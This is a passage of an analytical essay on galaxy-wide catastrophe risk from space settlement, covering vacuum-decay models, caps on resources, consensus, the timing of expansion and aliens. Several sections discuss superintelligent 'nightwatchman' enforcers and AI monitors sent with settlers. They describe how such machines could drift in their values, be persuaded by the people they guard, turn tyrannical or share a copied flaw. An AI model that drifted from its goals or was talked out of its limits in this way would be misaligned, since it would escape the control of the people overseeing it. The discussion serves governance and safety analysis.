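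The event horizon also limits contact within a civilisation. If settlers travel at almost the speed of light, only colonies less than halfway to the horizon can ever send a message home, because the outward trip and the returning signal together can't cover more than the distance to the horizon (Olson 2022, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*). Colonies in the other seven eighths of the settled volume can't destroy the home galaxy either, because a catastrophe would have to make the same journey as a message.

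### Would isolation make a civilisation safer?

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut galaxy groups off from one another completely. Ord calculates that this will take about 150 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Earlier estimates range from 100 to 175 billion years. Groups will lose contact sooner if everything sent between them travels slower than light. Ships limited to 2 per cent of the speed of light could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

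Until then, a war, a dangerous ideology or vacuum decay in one group could spread to others. Afterwards, each group would be safe from disasters in the others. But, as Ord noted in *The Precipice*, the groups also couldn't resettle one another, which would be a great loss.

Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015), in *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, calculated how long a civilisation divided among isolated regions would last if vacuum decay struck each region at random, at a constant rate. If one region lasts for a time T on average, the last of n regions to fail lasts for

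T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If isolated regions last for an average of T each, the first of n regions fails after an average of T/n. The next fails after another T/(n − 1), and so on until the last region, which lasts for another T. Two regions therefore last 1.5 times as long as one, ten last 2.9 times as long, and 20 billion last about 24 times as long. By comparison, ten settlements that could resettle one another within a century, and that each had a 10 per cent chance of failing per century, lasted a billion times as long as one.

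The real gain could be even smaller, because settlements start close together and one bubble might destroy several before they separate. For two settlements that start about five million light years apart, Kashyap and colleagues found a gain close to the full 50 per cent if T was more than 1.7 trillion years, but only about 20 per cent if T was 170 billion years.

Founding new civilisations would help for a while. Sen calculates that their number would have to grow eightfold every time the universe doubled in size to keep at least one within each horizon-sized volume. But each civilisation can use only the matter within its own horizon, so they would eventually run out of material for new ones.

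Isolation is much more valuable if the danger within each group declines quickly enough for the group to have some chance of lasting for ever. Suppose there are a billion isolated groups, and each has a one in a million chance of never starting a catastrophe. On average, 1,000 of them will last for ever. If any group could destroy all the others, the civilisation would survive only if all billion avoided starting a catastrophe, which is practically impossible.

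All of this depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density as space expands. Measurements are consistent with this, but some evidence casts doubt on it. A modest change in dark energy would leave a similar horizon. If the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no event horizon, and light from a catastrophe could eventually reach any galaxy.

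### Survivors at the frontier

An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models a civilisation that spreads between galaxies while some of them trigger vacuum decay. It assumes that triggering vacuum decay is possible.

In the simplest version, settlers leave their home galaxy in every direction at the speed of light. Some galaxies, chosen at random, trigger vacuum decay as soon as settlers arrive, and the others never do. The expected number of triggers within the event horizon is λ. Distances are scaled so that the horizon is at distance 1.

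A bubble that starts at distance x from home can travel only a further 1 − x, because the settlers used up x of the available distance getting there. It reaches a given galaxy only if the distance from home to the bubble's starting point, plus the distance from there to that galaxy, is no more than 1. The starting points that meet this condition form an ellipsoid, shaped like a rugby ball, with the home galaxy and the given galaxy at its foci.

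If the threatened galaxy is at distance d, the ellipsoid is 1 unit long and √(1 − d²) wide. Its volume is π(1 − d²)/6, compared with 4π/3 for everything within the horizon, so it contains a fraction (1 − d²)/8 of the whole. The average number of triggers that can reach the galaxy is λ times this fraction, and the chance that there are none is

e^(−λ(1 − d²)/8).

For the home galaxy, d is zero and the fraction is one eighth, which agrees with Olson's result for messages. If λ is 100, the home galaxy has about a one in 270,000 chance of surviving, and a galaxy halfway to the horizon has about a one in 12,000 chance. The chance rises to 9 per cent for a galaxy 0.9 of the way to the horizon, and to 78 per cent at 0.99.

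Averaging over all the galaxies within the horizon gives the share that survives. When λ is large, this share is close to 12/λ.

| Expected triggers (λ) | Share of galaxies that survive | Chance of survival if every trigger reached everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 10 | 64 per cent | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | 11.5 per cent | About 1 in 10^43 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 per cent | Practically zero |

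Many galaxies survive because settlers at the frontier move as fast as the bubbles behind them. A bubble can reach these settlers only if it starts beside or ahead of them, and bubbles that start near the horizon have almost no distance left to travel. With 100 triggers, more than half the surviving galaxies are among the last tenth to be settled. Even at the speed of light, settlers would take about 60 billion years to reach those galaxies.

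The loss would therefore be very large but not total. The surviving share also leaves out everything that happens in a galaxy before a bubble reaches it. With 100 triggers, the home galaxy would typically last about eight billion years, far longer than our species has existed.

The 12/λ rule gives a result much like the 1/g limit for settlements. If the civilisation settles M galaxies and each has a small chance p of triggering decay, λ is M × p, and the number that survive is M × 12/(M × p), or 12/p. If p is one in a million, about 12 million galaxies survive whether the civilisation settles all 20 billion within the horizon or only every tenth one.

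The model's weakest assumption is that a galaxy triggers decay either when settlers arrive or never. A galaxy at the frontier would be safe from the others, but its own inhabitants could still trigger decay at any later time. Even if its settlements met Ord's target, together they would start a catastrophe about once every 10,000 years. Nearly every galaxy would then destroy itself soon after settlers filled it, so only the most recently settled galaxies would be inhabited at any moment. For 12 per cent to survive permanently, most galaxies must have a good chance of never triggering decay.

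### If settlers travel more slowly than light

The appendix also covers settlers who travel below the speed of light and galaxies that take some time to trigger decay. Bubbles can catch up with slower ships, but a delay gives the ships a head start. The delay also shortens the range of each bubble, because the universe keeps expanding in the meantime. If τ is the delay and H is the rate of expansion, the range is multiplied by e^(−Hτ).

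If the settlers travel faster than e^(−Hτ) times the speed of light, the frontier stays ahead of the bubbles, and the surviving share falls gradually as triggers become more common, as it does when settlers travel at the speed of light. At speeds below that threshold, the bubbles catch the frontier too, and the surviving share falls exponentially.

Only extremely fast ships could stay ahead. The expansion rate corresponds to a time of about 14 billion years, and according to the post, settlers would probably need far less time than that to trigger decay if doing so is fairly easy. Ships would have to average about 99.99 per cent of the speed of light if settlers took a million years, or about 93 per cent if they took a billion. Ships at half the speed of light would stay ahead only if settlers in every galaxy took about ten billion years.

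The protection disappears quickly as settlers travel more slowly. If galaxies trigger decay when settlers arrive, and the settlers travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, decay from a share (1 − v)/(1 + v)³ of all the triggers in the settled region can reach a galaxy at the frontier. Frontier galaxies are the safest, so the last column of the table gives the highest chance of survival for any galaxy.

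| Speed of settlement | Share of triggers that can reach the frontier | Chance that a frontier galaxy survives 100 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | None | 100 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.13 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 15 per cent | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 10 per cent | 68 per cent | Practically zero |

At half the speed of light, settlers could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies, and 100 triggers would leave fewer than a thousand of them intact. At the speed of light, settlers could reach 20 billion galaxies, and the same number of triggers would leave more than two billion intact.

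## Can a civilisation grow without multiplying the danger?

Outrunning a catastrophe would save only the settlements at the frontier, so most proposals for safe growth try to stop anyone from starting one. In the February 2026 sequel, Stone sorts these proposals by the three features that make a catastrophe seem inevitable: actors are powerful enough to start one, divergent enough to make separate decisions, and abundant, meaning that they occupy many places. Removing any one would reduce the danger. Stone also considers each plan's drawbacks. A good plan would leave most of the galaxy's resources available for good purposes, avoid creating suffering and let people choose their own goals.

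The earlier model needs one more term to describe these proposals. Let f be the fraction of settlements that are able to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and let g now apply only to them. The total risk per century is then about

q^N + f × N × g.

| Feature removed | Proposal | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A cap on what each settlement may own | Lowers f |
| Divergence | A common constitution, or moral agreement | Lowers g |
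| Divergence | The same governing system everywhere | Leaves fewer independent chances than f × N |
| Abundance | Settlements with no powerful inhabitants | Lowers f while N grows |

### Limiting what a settlement can own

Stone suggests capping each settlement's resources just below the smallest amount that would let anyone start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, whether that is one star or a million. The cap would work only against dangers that need enormous energy, such as vacuum decay, strange matter or wormholes. It would not stop a contagious idea or a self-copying probe that a small factory could build.

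The cap would also have to cover stored energy. If an experiment needed as much energy as 100 stars release in a year, a settlement that captured the whole output of one star could store enough in a century.

Settlements could also pool their resources and pass the limit together. Stone points out that they might do so for harmless reasons, such as a wish to merge their cultures. Distance would help inspectors, because gathering the energy in one place would be slow. The 100 star systems nearest to the Sun lie within roughly 20 light years, so this would take about 20 years at the speed of light, or about 200 years in ships at a tenth of that speed.

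Stone imagines a single authority that would enforce the cap. It would be allowed to own more than anyone else, enough to eliminate a settlement that takes too much. It would also draw borders, oversee communications and spend its wealth on good causes in the meantime. But it could become corrupt, its values could drift, or it could start a catastrophe itself.

Stone also asks how the enforcer should distribute its forces. Near the Sun, a base whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could respond within a century to alarms from about seven systems, including its own. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion systems would need about 14 billion bases. With only 100,000 bases, each would have to cover a million systems. If stars everywhere were as far apart as they are near the Sun, the furthest of those systems would be about 470 light years from its base, and help would arrive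 about 5,200 years after it sent an alarm.

Billions of bases would be safe only if the cap were far below the dangerous level. If triggering vacuum decay took 100 stars and each settlement had one star, a base with ten could overpower its neighbours without being able to trigger the decay. If one star were enough, every base could trigger it, and the cap would lower f only from one to about one in seven.

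Stone's alternative is for settlements to combine against any that grows too large. All would have a reason to, since none would want a neighbour that could dominate it. But among billions of settlements with different values, a few would probably decide that the size limit was foolish and join forces to exceed it.

Controlling particular equipment may be easier than controlling wealth. To reduce the risk of engineered diseases on Earth, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. A civilisation could similarly let a few guarded sites run giant accelerator experiments for everybody. However, scientists 1,000 light years away would wait at least 2,000 years for their results, and might prefer to build their own accelerators. Bostrom thinks such targeted measures give only partial protection, and only against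 a limited set of dangers.

### Getting settlements to agree

Ord has long favoured a common constitution that would forbid settlements from attacking one another, preparing advanced weapons to do so, or improperly seizing new territory. This would lower g by preventing deliberate attacks. If attacks made up half the risk, full compliance would halve g, but the total risk would return to its old level once the number of settlements doubled.

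The constitution could also ban dangerous experiments, but somebody would have to interpret and enforce it for millions of years. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced artificial intelligence, describes how machines might do this. The founders would give an AI the goal of enforcing the constitution and the power to do so, and would store copies of the AI in several places. As later versions learned and changed, people could reload the original to check that the new versions still had the same goals. They could also ask the original to interpret the constitution, and treat its answers as final. But the original might not recognise a danger its makers had never imagined.

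Stone also suggests sending the same governing system to every star, with updates from a central settlement about new dangers and changes in moral thinking. If all settlements make the same choices, there are fewer independent chances for a catastrophe to start. But updates can't travel faster than light. If scientists at the centre of the galaxy discovered an easy way to trigger vacuum decay, their warning would take 50,000 years to reach the edge, and people there might make the same discovery before it arrived.

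Settlements might also come to agree without anybody enforcing it. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If some moral truths don't depend on anybody's opinion, advanced civilisations may all discover them. Evolution, the advantages of cooperation or similarly designed machines might also lead them to the same views. They would only need to agree that nobody should take risks that could destroy everyone.

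That agreement would have to be almost universal. If all but one in 100 million settlements reached it, a full galaxy would still contain about 1,000 that had not. Agreement would not prevent accidents either, and settlements could converge on a dangerous view. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe is a desire to end suffering on an enormous scale. If every settlement considered this worth any sacrifice, the galaxy would be in great danger.

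Two readers of Stone's first essay, Sharmake and OscarD, suggested that distant settlements could rely on acausal trade, in which parties cooperate without exchanging messages because each can predict what the other wants and will do. Two settlements would both have a reason to keep a bargain if each could predict that the other would keep it only in return. Stone doubted that anybody could be confident enough in this to rely on it. The predictions would have to be accurate for societies that had changed separately for thousands of years, and a settlement that wanted nothing from the others would have no reason to cooperate.

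### Settlements that can't destroy the galaxy

Ord suggested making almost every settlement incapable of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Some would have no people and would either collect energy for a later project or produce happiness. Others would be contented societies with little technology, or machine-maintained virtual worlds whose inhabitants could not affect anything outside.

Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion settlements and its people will tolerate a total risk of 1 per cent per century. The table compares the case where every settlement can start a catastrophe with the case where only one in a million can.

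| | Every settlement capable | One in a million capable |
|---|---|---|
| Number of capable settlements | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| Highest tolerable chance for each, per century | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 million |
| Total risk if each has a 1 in a million chance | Practically certain | 9.5 per cent |
| Total risk if each has a 1 in a billion chance | Practically certain | 0.01 per cent |

Ord doubted that anybody could get the risk down to one in ten trillion. A standard of one in ten million is a million times less strict, though still very demanding for a government with its own laboratories and rivals. It is close to the upper limit that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated for the natural risk of vacuum decay.

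The other settlements would have to be almost perfectly harmless. If each had a one in a trillion chance of starting a catastrophe per century, the total risk would be about 10 per cent per century. Restrictions could also weaken over time. If one in a million restricted settlements escaped their restrictions each century and stayed free, there would be about 1.1 million capable settlements after ten centuries. Even if each kept to the one in ten million limit, the total risk by then would be about 10 per cent per century.

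If the restrictions held, growth would become valuable again, because a harmless settlement adds value without shortening the life expectancy of the rest. On Ord's figures, a civilisation with six capable settlements and any number of harmless ones would face a total risk of about seven in a million per century. If it filled the galaxy, and each harmless settlement was worth as much as an ordinary one, its expected total would be about 1.4 × 10^16 settlement-centuries. In the earlier model, the expected total could not exceed 1/g settlement-centuries, which is one million on the same figures.

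The civilisation would still need several capable settlements, because many of the harmless ones would be useless as backups. If everyone lived around one star while robots collected energy from the others, Ord's 10 per cent local risk would apply to the whole population.

Bringing the collected energy home, as Stone suggests, would also concentrate power. A home system that received the output of a thousand stars might be able to run experiments that a single star could not support. One such system would be much safer than billions, but its inhabitants would have to be extremely careful.

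Low-technology societies might not stay that way. Only about 400 years separate Galileo's first telescope from the Large Hadron Collider, so a more powerful authority would have to watch these worlds and be ready to stop their scientists. Their people also could not deflect an asteroid or resettle a ruined neighbour.

Virtual worlds seem more promising. Stone sees few practical obstacles to them if digital minds can have experiences, though the philosopher David Pearce argues that digital minds can't. They might also need less energy than biological minds. The danger would come from the machines that ran these worlds, which would control all the energy and equipment outside them. A flaw in a widely copied program could make billions of these machines dangerous, and the inhabitants might persuade the machines to act for them. In a reply to one reader, Stone suggested sending a machine capable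 enough to create the digital minds from blueprints but not superintelligent. Such a machine should be less likely to invent a new way of destroying the galaxy.

Ord's last option was to find every danger in advance and build several layers of protection against each. Stone thinks people today know fewer than half of the dangers, so nobody could do this soon, and people may never know whether they have found every danger.

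### Would a galactic government have to be a god?

In June 2025, Stone set out six requirements for a government that could prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes:

1. It must spread through space ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
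5. It has, or can call on, enough power to stop anybody.
6. It can identify new alien civilisations and either absorb them or work with them.

Stone said that the requirements for knowledge, observation and power basically describe God. Humanity might therefore need to create a godlike being, or at least a superintelligence, before settling other stars.

A government could fall somewhat short of this and still keep the risk tolerable. Suppose each of 100 billion settlements would have a one in a million chance per century of starting a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. There would be about 100,000 attempts per century, and the government could have a one in ten million chance of missing each one without the total risk exceeding 1 per cent. No police force comes close to that. Commercial aviation has roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, but people on board rarely try to cause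 one.

Some readers thought much simpler arrangements would be enough. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, expected people to find a way to enforce laws, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing dangerous things. Jacob Watts proposed a network of machines that would look only for specific dangers, such as preparations for vacuum decay, and instantly delete all other data. The network would alert others but have little power itself. Watts thought a poor farming world might need almost no oversight, while the head of a firm with dangerous technology might need a great deal.

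The weakness of an alarm is that help takes time to arrive. According to The Space Review, a signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes, so monitors within one planetary system could consult one another fairly quickly. But if the alarm came from the star nearest to the Sun, a ship sent from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 47 years after the alarm went out, and even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive about eight and a half years after it.

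Stone asked Watts whether somebody could trigger vacuum decay before help arrived. That depends on how early the monitors notice and how long the preparations take. If the equipment took a century to build, neighbours might have time to intervene, but if a settlement had already built a giant accelerator for ordinary research, somebody might be able to misuse it within a day. In the 2026 sequel, Stone was more optimistic about Watts's idea, because advanced monitoring could probably detect an attempt long before anybody began building the equipment.

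The neighbours would also need to be able to stop the settlement once they arrived. If defence has a large advantage, the settlement could hold them off. A monitor that can only call for help might fail because interstellar war is so difficult.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting the enforcer inside each settlement. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent machine that remained more powerful than anybody in the new settlement. It would monitor heavy industry and computer use, and prevent the few things that a universal code prohibited. No probe could leave the settlement for another star without a copy of the machine. The inhabitants would govern themselves in all other matters.

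This more detailed version of Shlegeris's suggestion deals with distance much better than an alarm would, but it is far more intrusive than the network Watts first described. Watts acknowledged that privacy might be very hard to preserve if enforcement had to be local, powerful and well informed.

A nightwatchman could still miss a danger it didn't know about. Forethought suggests that anyone who finds a new way to destroy the universe should share it with all the nightwatchmen, and that everyone could vote to add new prohibitions. In a full galaxy, announcing a vote from the centre would take 50,000 years, collecting the votes another 50,000, and putting the result into effect 50,000 more. Messages about new dangers would also have to be secret and impossible to forge, since they would contain instructions for destroying the universe. If there were nightwatchmen only in inhabited systems,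 they would not see hostile probes multiplying in empty ones.

The system would also have gaps if the first ships left before it was ready. A commenter on Stone's essay on the forum LessWrong argued that superintelligence would almost certainly control all settled space before an interstellar civilisation existed. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before superintelligence took control. Later ships could probably catch up with it, Stone added, but the settlers might refuse to let a machine govern them.

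### What could central control cost?

Stone admits that such a government sounds very authoritarian. The traditional argument for accepting one, as Nautilus describes it, comes from Thomas Hobbes. He reasoned that people who can't fully trust one another should set up an authority, the Leviathan, with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Future species could perhaps create a cosmic Leviathan to keep the peace.

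On Earth, rulers depend on the people they rule, who can strike, desert or revolt. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A nightwatchman would never need the people it watched, and they could not remove it. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the machine would enforce only the narrow code.

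A mistake in the code could last as long as the machines that enforced it. If Europeans had written such a code in 1700 and made it permanent, it would probably have allowed slavery. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people evade or rewrite it. Even a ban on obvious evils is hard to write. The space supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges that even a superintelligence might need considerable thought to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

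Identical nightwatchmen could also all fail together. Forethought suggests using several designs to enforce the same code, but notes that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Whether using several designs helps depends on the flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that would let a galaxy-wide catastrophe through, and a separate 1 per cent chance of one that would turn it against the people it guards. With one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole galaxy falls under tyranny. With ten independent designs, that is practically impossible, though there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one design becomes tyrannical where it is used. But the chance that at least one design would let through a catastrophe that destroys everybody also rises to about 10 per cent.

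Engineers faced the same problem with parallel diodes. Connecting diodes in series protects against the opposite failure, and a civilisation could similarly put two designs in every settlement and let either forbid an experiment. Both would then have to be flawed to allow a catastrophe, which reduces that chance to one in 10,000 if only one pair of designs is in use. But the chance that at least one of the two would turn on the inhabitants is about 2 per cent.

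Central control could also make the galaxy less varied. OscarD, who had suggested some conformity for the sake of safety, worried that it would be bad for liberalism and for the diversity of good ways to live. How much variety would be lost depends largely on what has to be uniform. A ban on giant accelerators would leave almost every way of life open, but a government might have to control what people said to one another to stop contagious ideas.

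A government that lasted for ever could also make suffering permanent. Stone calls this the worst possible scenario and thinks that destroying the galaxy might sometimes be preferable. The June 2025 essay mentions a back door that would allow a galaxy-wide catastrophe if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering. The back door would be extremely dangerous, because anybody who could fake evidence of such suffering could use it to kill everyone. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, who wrote *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), would not allow irreversible settlement to begin until people had shown they could reliably limit suffering.

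Aviel Parrack had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, but came to think it might be necessary even if defenders had the advantage in war. Strong defences would protect peaceful settlements from conquest, but they would also protect a settlement that tortured its inhabitants from anybody who wanted to rescue them. Parrack also worried that settlements that cared only about growth would gain resources faster than those that spent some of theirs on art and happiness, and might eventually dominate the galaxy. Forethought argues that settlers might also waste much of the galaxy's energy in a race to claim it.

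These are good reasons for some oversight, but they concern cruelty and waste more than survival. They apply even to settlements that could never start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, because torture could still happen in a virtual world that can't affect its neighbours. But strong defences would also protect a nightwatchman that had become a tyrant. According to Forethought, such defences could preserve the first division of the stars indefinitely, so whoever claimed most of them at the start could keep them.

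Parrack proposed giving the power to use force only to verifiably trustworthy machines, and strictly limiting what those machines could do. Most people would probably be digital and could live almost as they liked in virtual worlds, with a limit on suffering. The strictest rules would apply only in the physical world, where few of them would want to live. This would make control much less of a burden, but it requires a way to prove that a machine is trustworthy, which nobody has yet.

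Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for a catastrophe in one to reach another. Most people who ever live might live after that point. But gravity will still hold the Milky Way together, so its settlements could still destroy one another, and nobody would be left to stop a cruel settlement.

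## Should the danger change whether, when or how fast to expand?

Nobody can yet build a nightwatchman or prove that a settlement is harmless, so people who take these dangers seriously disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some would stay close to home for centuries or permanently, while others think staying is riskier than expanding.

### The case for restraint

Torres argued in Nautilus that people on different planets would evolve differently, and would probably alter their own bodies and minds much faster than evolution could. Eventually they might be unable to talk to one another, or to tell whether the others were conscious. Distrust would then lead to what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One side arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, and they may end up at war although both wanted peace.

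On Earth a government can stop this spiral, but Torres doubts that one could do so between stars, where help would arrive decades or centuries late. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because a settlement with billions of possible enemies might never learn which of them had attacked it. Torres probably overstates this problem, because only about 100 star systems lie within 20 light years of the Sun. Most weapons sent from further away would take much longer to arrive, although a self-copying probe could come from anywhere.

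Torres was answering Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome. Torres prefers "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concludes that the longer humanity delays settling space, the better. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that Torres's argument shows only that a terrible war is possible, and that people can find far-fetched possibilities to count against almost anything. It adds that isolation should make war less likely, since societies 200 light years apart share no resources and have little to fight over. This is a good answer to the fear of war, but it doesn't address accidents, which can happen without any conflict.

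Deudney's *Dark Skies* focuses more on the Solar System. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Deudney concludes that people should not settle space at all, or not for several centuries. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists some of the threats he thinks expansion would make more likely, including "natural threat amplification" and "hierarchy enablement". For example, people who could move asteroids to mine them could also steer one towards the Earth, and conflict between colonies could encourage totalitarian government.

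Rendall quotes Deudney, who compares the settled Solar System to the scattered islands of Polynesia, but with hydrogen bombs. Rendall argues that long journeys would give the target of an attack time to prepare. This is more convincing for attacks between stars than between planets, because spacecraft already reach Mars in well under a year.

Stone proposes a narrower restriction, which would ban interstellar travel until people understand the galaxy-wide dangers and know how to govern against them. Stone's simplest reason is that humanity has no idea what it is doing. Timing also matters, because a single agreement could cover every possible launch while everybody still lives in one planetary system, but never again once settlers have left. Stone cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that gave a 25 per cent chance of people setting out for another star by 2116, and a 50 per cent chance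 by 2248. Machines could leave much sooner, since they need no food or air.

### The case for expansion

In the long run, people will have to leave the Earth to survive. Torres accepts that the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to Torres, Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact causing human extinction is one in 100 million per year. On that estimate, about ten such asteroids would hit the Earth in a billion years, and the chance of avoiding them all would be about one in 22,000. People might learn to deflect asteroids, but other natural disasters would remain.

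Ćirković also thinks that Torres misunderstands humanity's descendants. Aggression and the defence of territory come from natural selection, and he expects beings who design themselves to leave both behind. A society of digital minds that could copy themselves easily would have no genes to pass on and little reason to compete for space. But fear can cause a security dilemma without any aggressive instinct, so this objection weakens Torres's argument less than it seems to. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but he thinks Torres needs to show that they would often lead to war.

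War for plunder would make little sense in a galaxy with so much unclaimed matter. Even if settlers occupied 99 per cent of the Milky Way's stars, one to four billion would remain undefended. Defenders could also destroy what the attackers came for. Fanatics might still want to spread their beliefs by force, but Ćirković points out that radio takes far fewer resources than an invasion fleet, and that modern religions rely more on television preachers than on crusades.

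His argument against galaxy-destroying weapons is weaker. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But a weapon only has to kill the inhabitants, and neither self-copying probes nor vacuum decay would need to move the stars. He also calls the idea that our vacuum is unstable pure speculation, although the Standard Model predicts that it probably is.

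Ćirković's most serious objection is that Torres's argument also supports suppressing people's freedom to differ at home, which he finds repugnant. He expects future people to become more varied even if they all stay on Earth, where their enemies can reach them far more easily. If variety leads to war, it would therefore be dangerous there too. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. This counts against any plan to keep people alike, but Stone's ban would only stop them from leaving.

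The dispute has become more bitter since then. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) attacks critics who ask which part of humanity a space settlement would save. A group of philosophers led by James Johnson-Schwartz had argued that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants, since everyone left on Earth would still die in a global disaster. Ćirković replies that nobody would have raised this objection to eradicating smallpox. The comparison doesn't quite work, because eradication protected everyone from smallpox, while a settlement would protect the species but not the people who stay on Earth.

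### What would it cost to wait?

The need to leave eventually is a weak reason to hurry. By the asteroid estimate, waiting another 1,000 years adds a risk of only one in 100,000. Ord's estimate for all natural risks together is one in 10,000 per century, or about one in 1,000 over that period.

Waiting also puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach. A delay of 1,000 years would lose about 3,000 of the 20 billion that humanity could still reach, or about one in seven million. If those 1,000 years of research reduced the chance of a disastrous expansion by one percentage point, the gain would be about ten times the combined loss from natural disasters and lost galaxies.

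The greater danger of waiting comes from disasters that people cause. If these carried a risk of 1 per cent per century, a civilisation confined to one planet would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of ending within 1,000 years. A few settlements elsewhere in the Solar System would reduce that risk if the disasters were local. Ćirković notes that messages within the Solar System take only minutes or hours, so most of Torres's worries about distant, divergent species do not apply there. One could therefore support both a settlement on Mars and a ban on travel to other stars.

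Deudney would object because he expects the trouble to start in the Solar System. Stone is also unsure about Mars. Almost no disaster would make Earth less habitable than Mars is now, so Stone would make Earth safer before exporting a fragile society.

### Can a launch be undone?

The case for a ban is strongest if the first launch can't be reversed. Settlements could keep founding others until nobody on Earth could stop the expansion. If each settlement founded a new one every 1,000 years, one would become about 1,000 in 10,000 years. But a group of settlements dies out if they fail faster than they found new ones, as in the model of butterfly populations. Stone therefore went too far in telling one reader that a single mission able to spread in this way would almost inevitably lead to a galactic civilisation.

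A slow first ship would leave plenty of time to change plans. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, it would take 425 years to reach the nearest star. A ship ten times as fast could set off 380 years later and still arrive first. Stone thinks the first settlers would probably not move on as soon as they could, so a later mission could meet them and invite them to join a common government.

A fast first ship would be harder to overtake. At half the speed of light, it would arrive in eight and a half years, and a pursuer travelling at almost the speed of light would have to leave within about four years to beat it. Stone also accepts that catching up would be hard if the settlers built self-copying probes. A launch is therefore harder to reverse if the first ships are fast or can copy themselves.

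Even a colony that is easy to reach may be hard to control. Stone recalls Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would already be the point of no return, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and Earth could not control its actions. Ships could reach it within months, but the colonists might refuse orders, and if defence had the advantage, nobody could force them to obey.

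Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, doubted that anybody would expand before solving the problem. He expected interstellar travel to be so slow and difficult that very capable artificial intelligence would arrive first, leaving plenty of time to find a solution. If he is right, a ban would rarely stop anybody. Stone replied that technology might advance faster than wisdom, and somebody might then launch many ships too hastily. A ban would be useful in that case, but whoever enforced it would have to stop the group most eager to leave.

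Jelle Donders argued that once ships can travel at more than half the speed of light, it becomes less clear whether waiting is good, because leaving early might put some settlers ahead of a later disaster. But only ships travelling close to the speed of light would gain much from a head start on vacuum decay.

### What if other civilisations exist?

Torres assumes that no other technological species could settle the universe, and Stone's plan for a ban relies on a similar assumption. If other species could settle it, our staying small would not keep the number of dangerous actors low. In the table, every settlement, human or alien, is assumed to have a one in a trillion chance per century of starting a catastrophe that could reach us.

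| Alien settlements within reach | Total risk per century if humans have six settlements | Total risk per century if humans have a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 in a trillion | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 billion | 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 billion | 9.5 per cent | 9.6 per cent |

If humanity is alone, restraint makes an enormous difference. Among 100 billion alien settlements, it makes almost none.

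Ćirković thinks Torres's argument fails because other intelligent species could settle space too. If space settlement always leads to war, aliens who have settled space will find the Earth an easy target. If it doesn't, Torres has no reason to oppose it, and humans who stay at home may end up living in a kind of nature reserve, surrounded by kinder species. Even if humanity is the first intelligent species in the galaxy, giving up settlement only leaves the stars to a later one.

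By 2026, Stone also thought the existence of aliens might strengthen the case for rapid expansion. A small civilisation could have no influence over how the galaxy was governed, and would have to rely on others to prevent catastrophes they might not care about. The earlier essay had suggested spreading as fast as possible once a safe government was ready, to prevent independent civilisations from arising or to work with those that did.

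New human settlements add to the total risk, so expanding quickly would help only if it reduced the danger from aliens by more than the settlements added. It can't do that if aliens have already filled the galaxy, or if a vacuum-decay bubble is on its way. It might if aliens are only slightly behind us or have not evolved yet, because humans could then reach their star systems first and supervise whoever appeared there.

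We are unlikely to be in a close race with aliens to settle the galaxy. If civilisations arise at random over about nine billion years, the chance that a particular one arose within the last million years is about one in 9,000. Most of the others would be far ahead of us or would not exist yet, so a pause of 1,000 years would rarely change which civilisation expanded first. The possibility of aliens is therefore a much better argument against never expanding than against a temporary ban. It would also be dangerous for every civilisation to accept this argument, since each would rush to expand for fear that another might.

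### How much is the far future worth?

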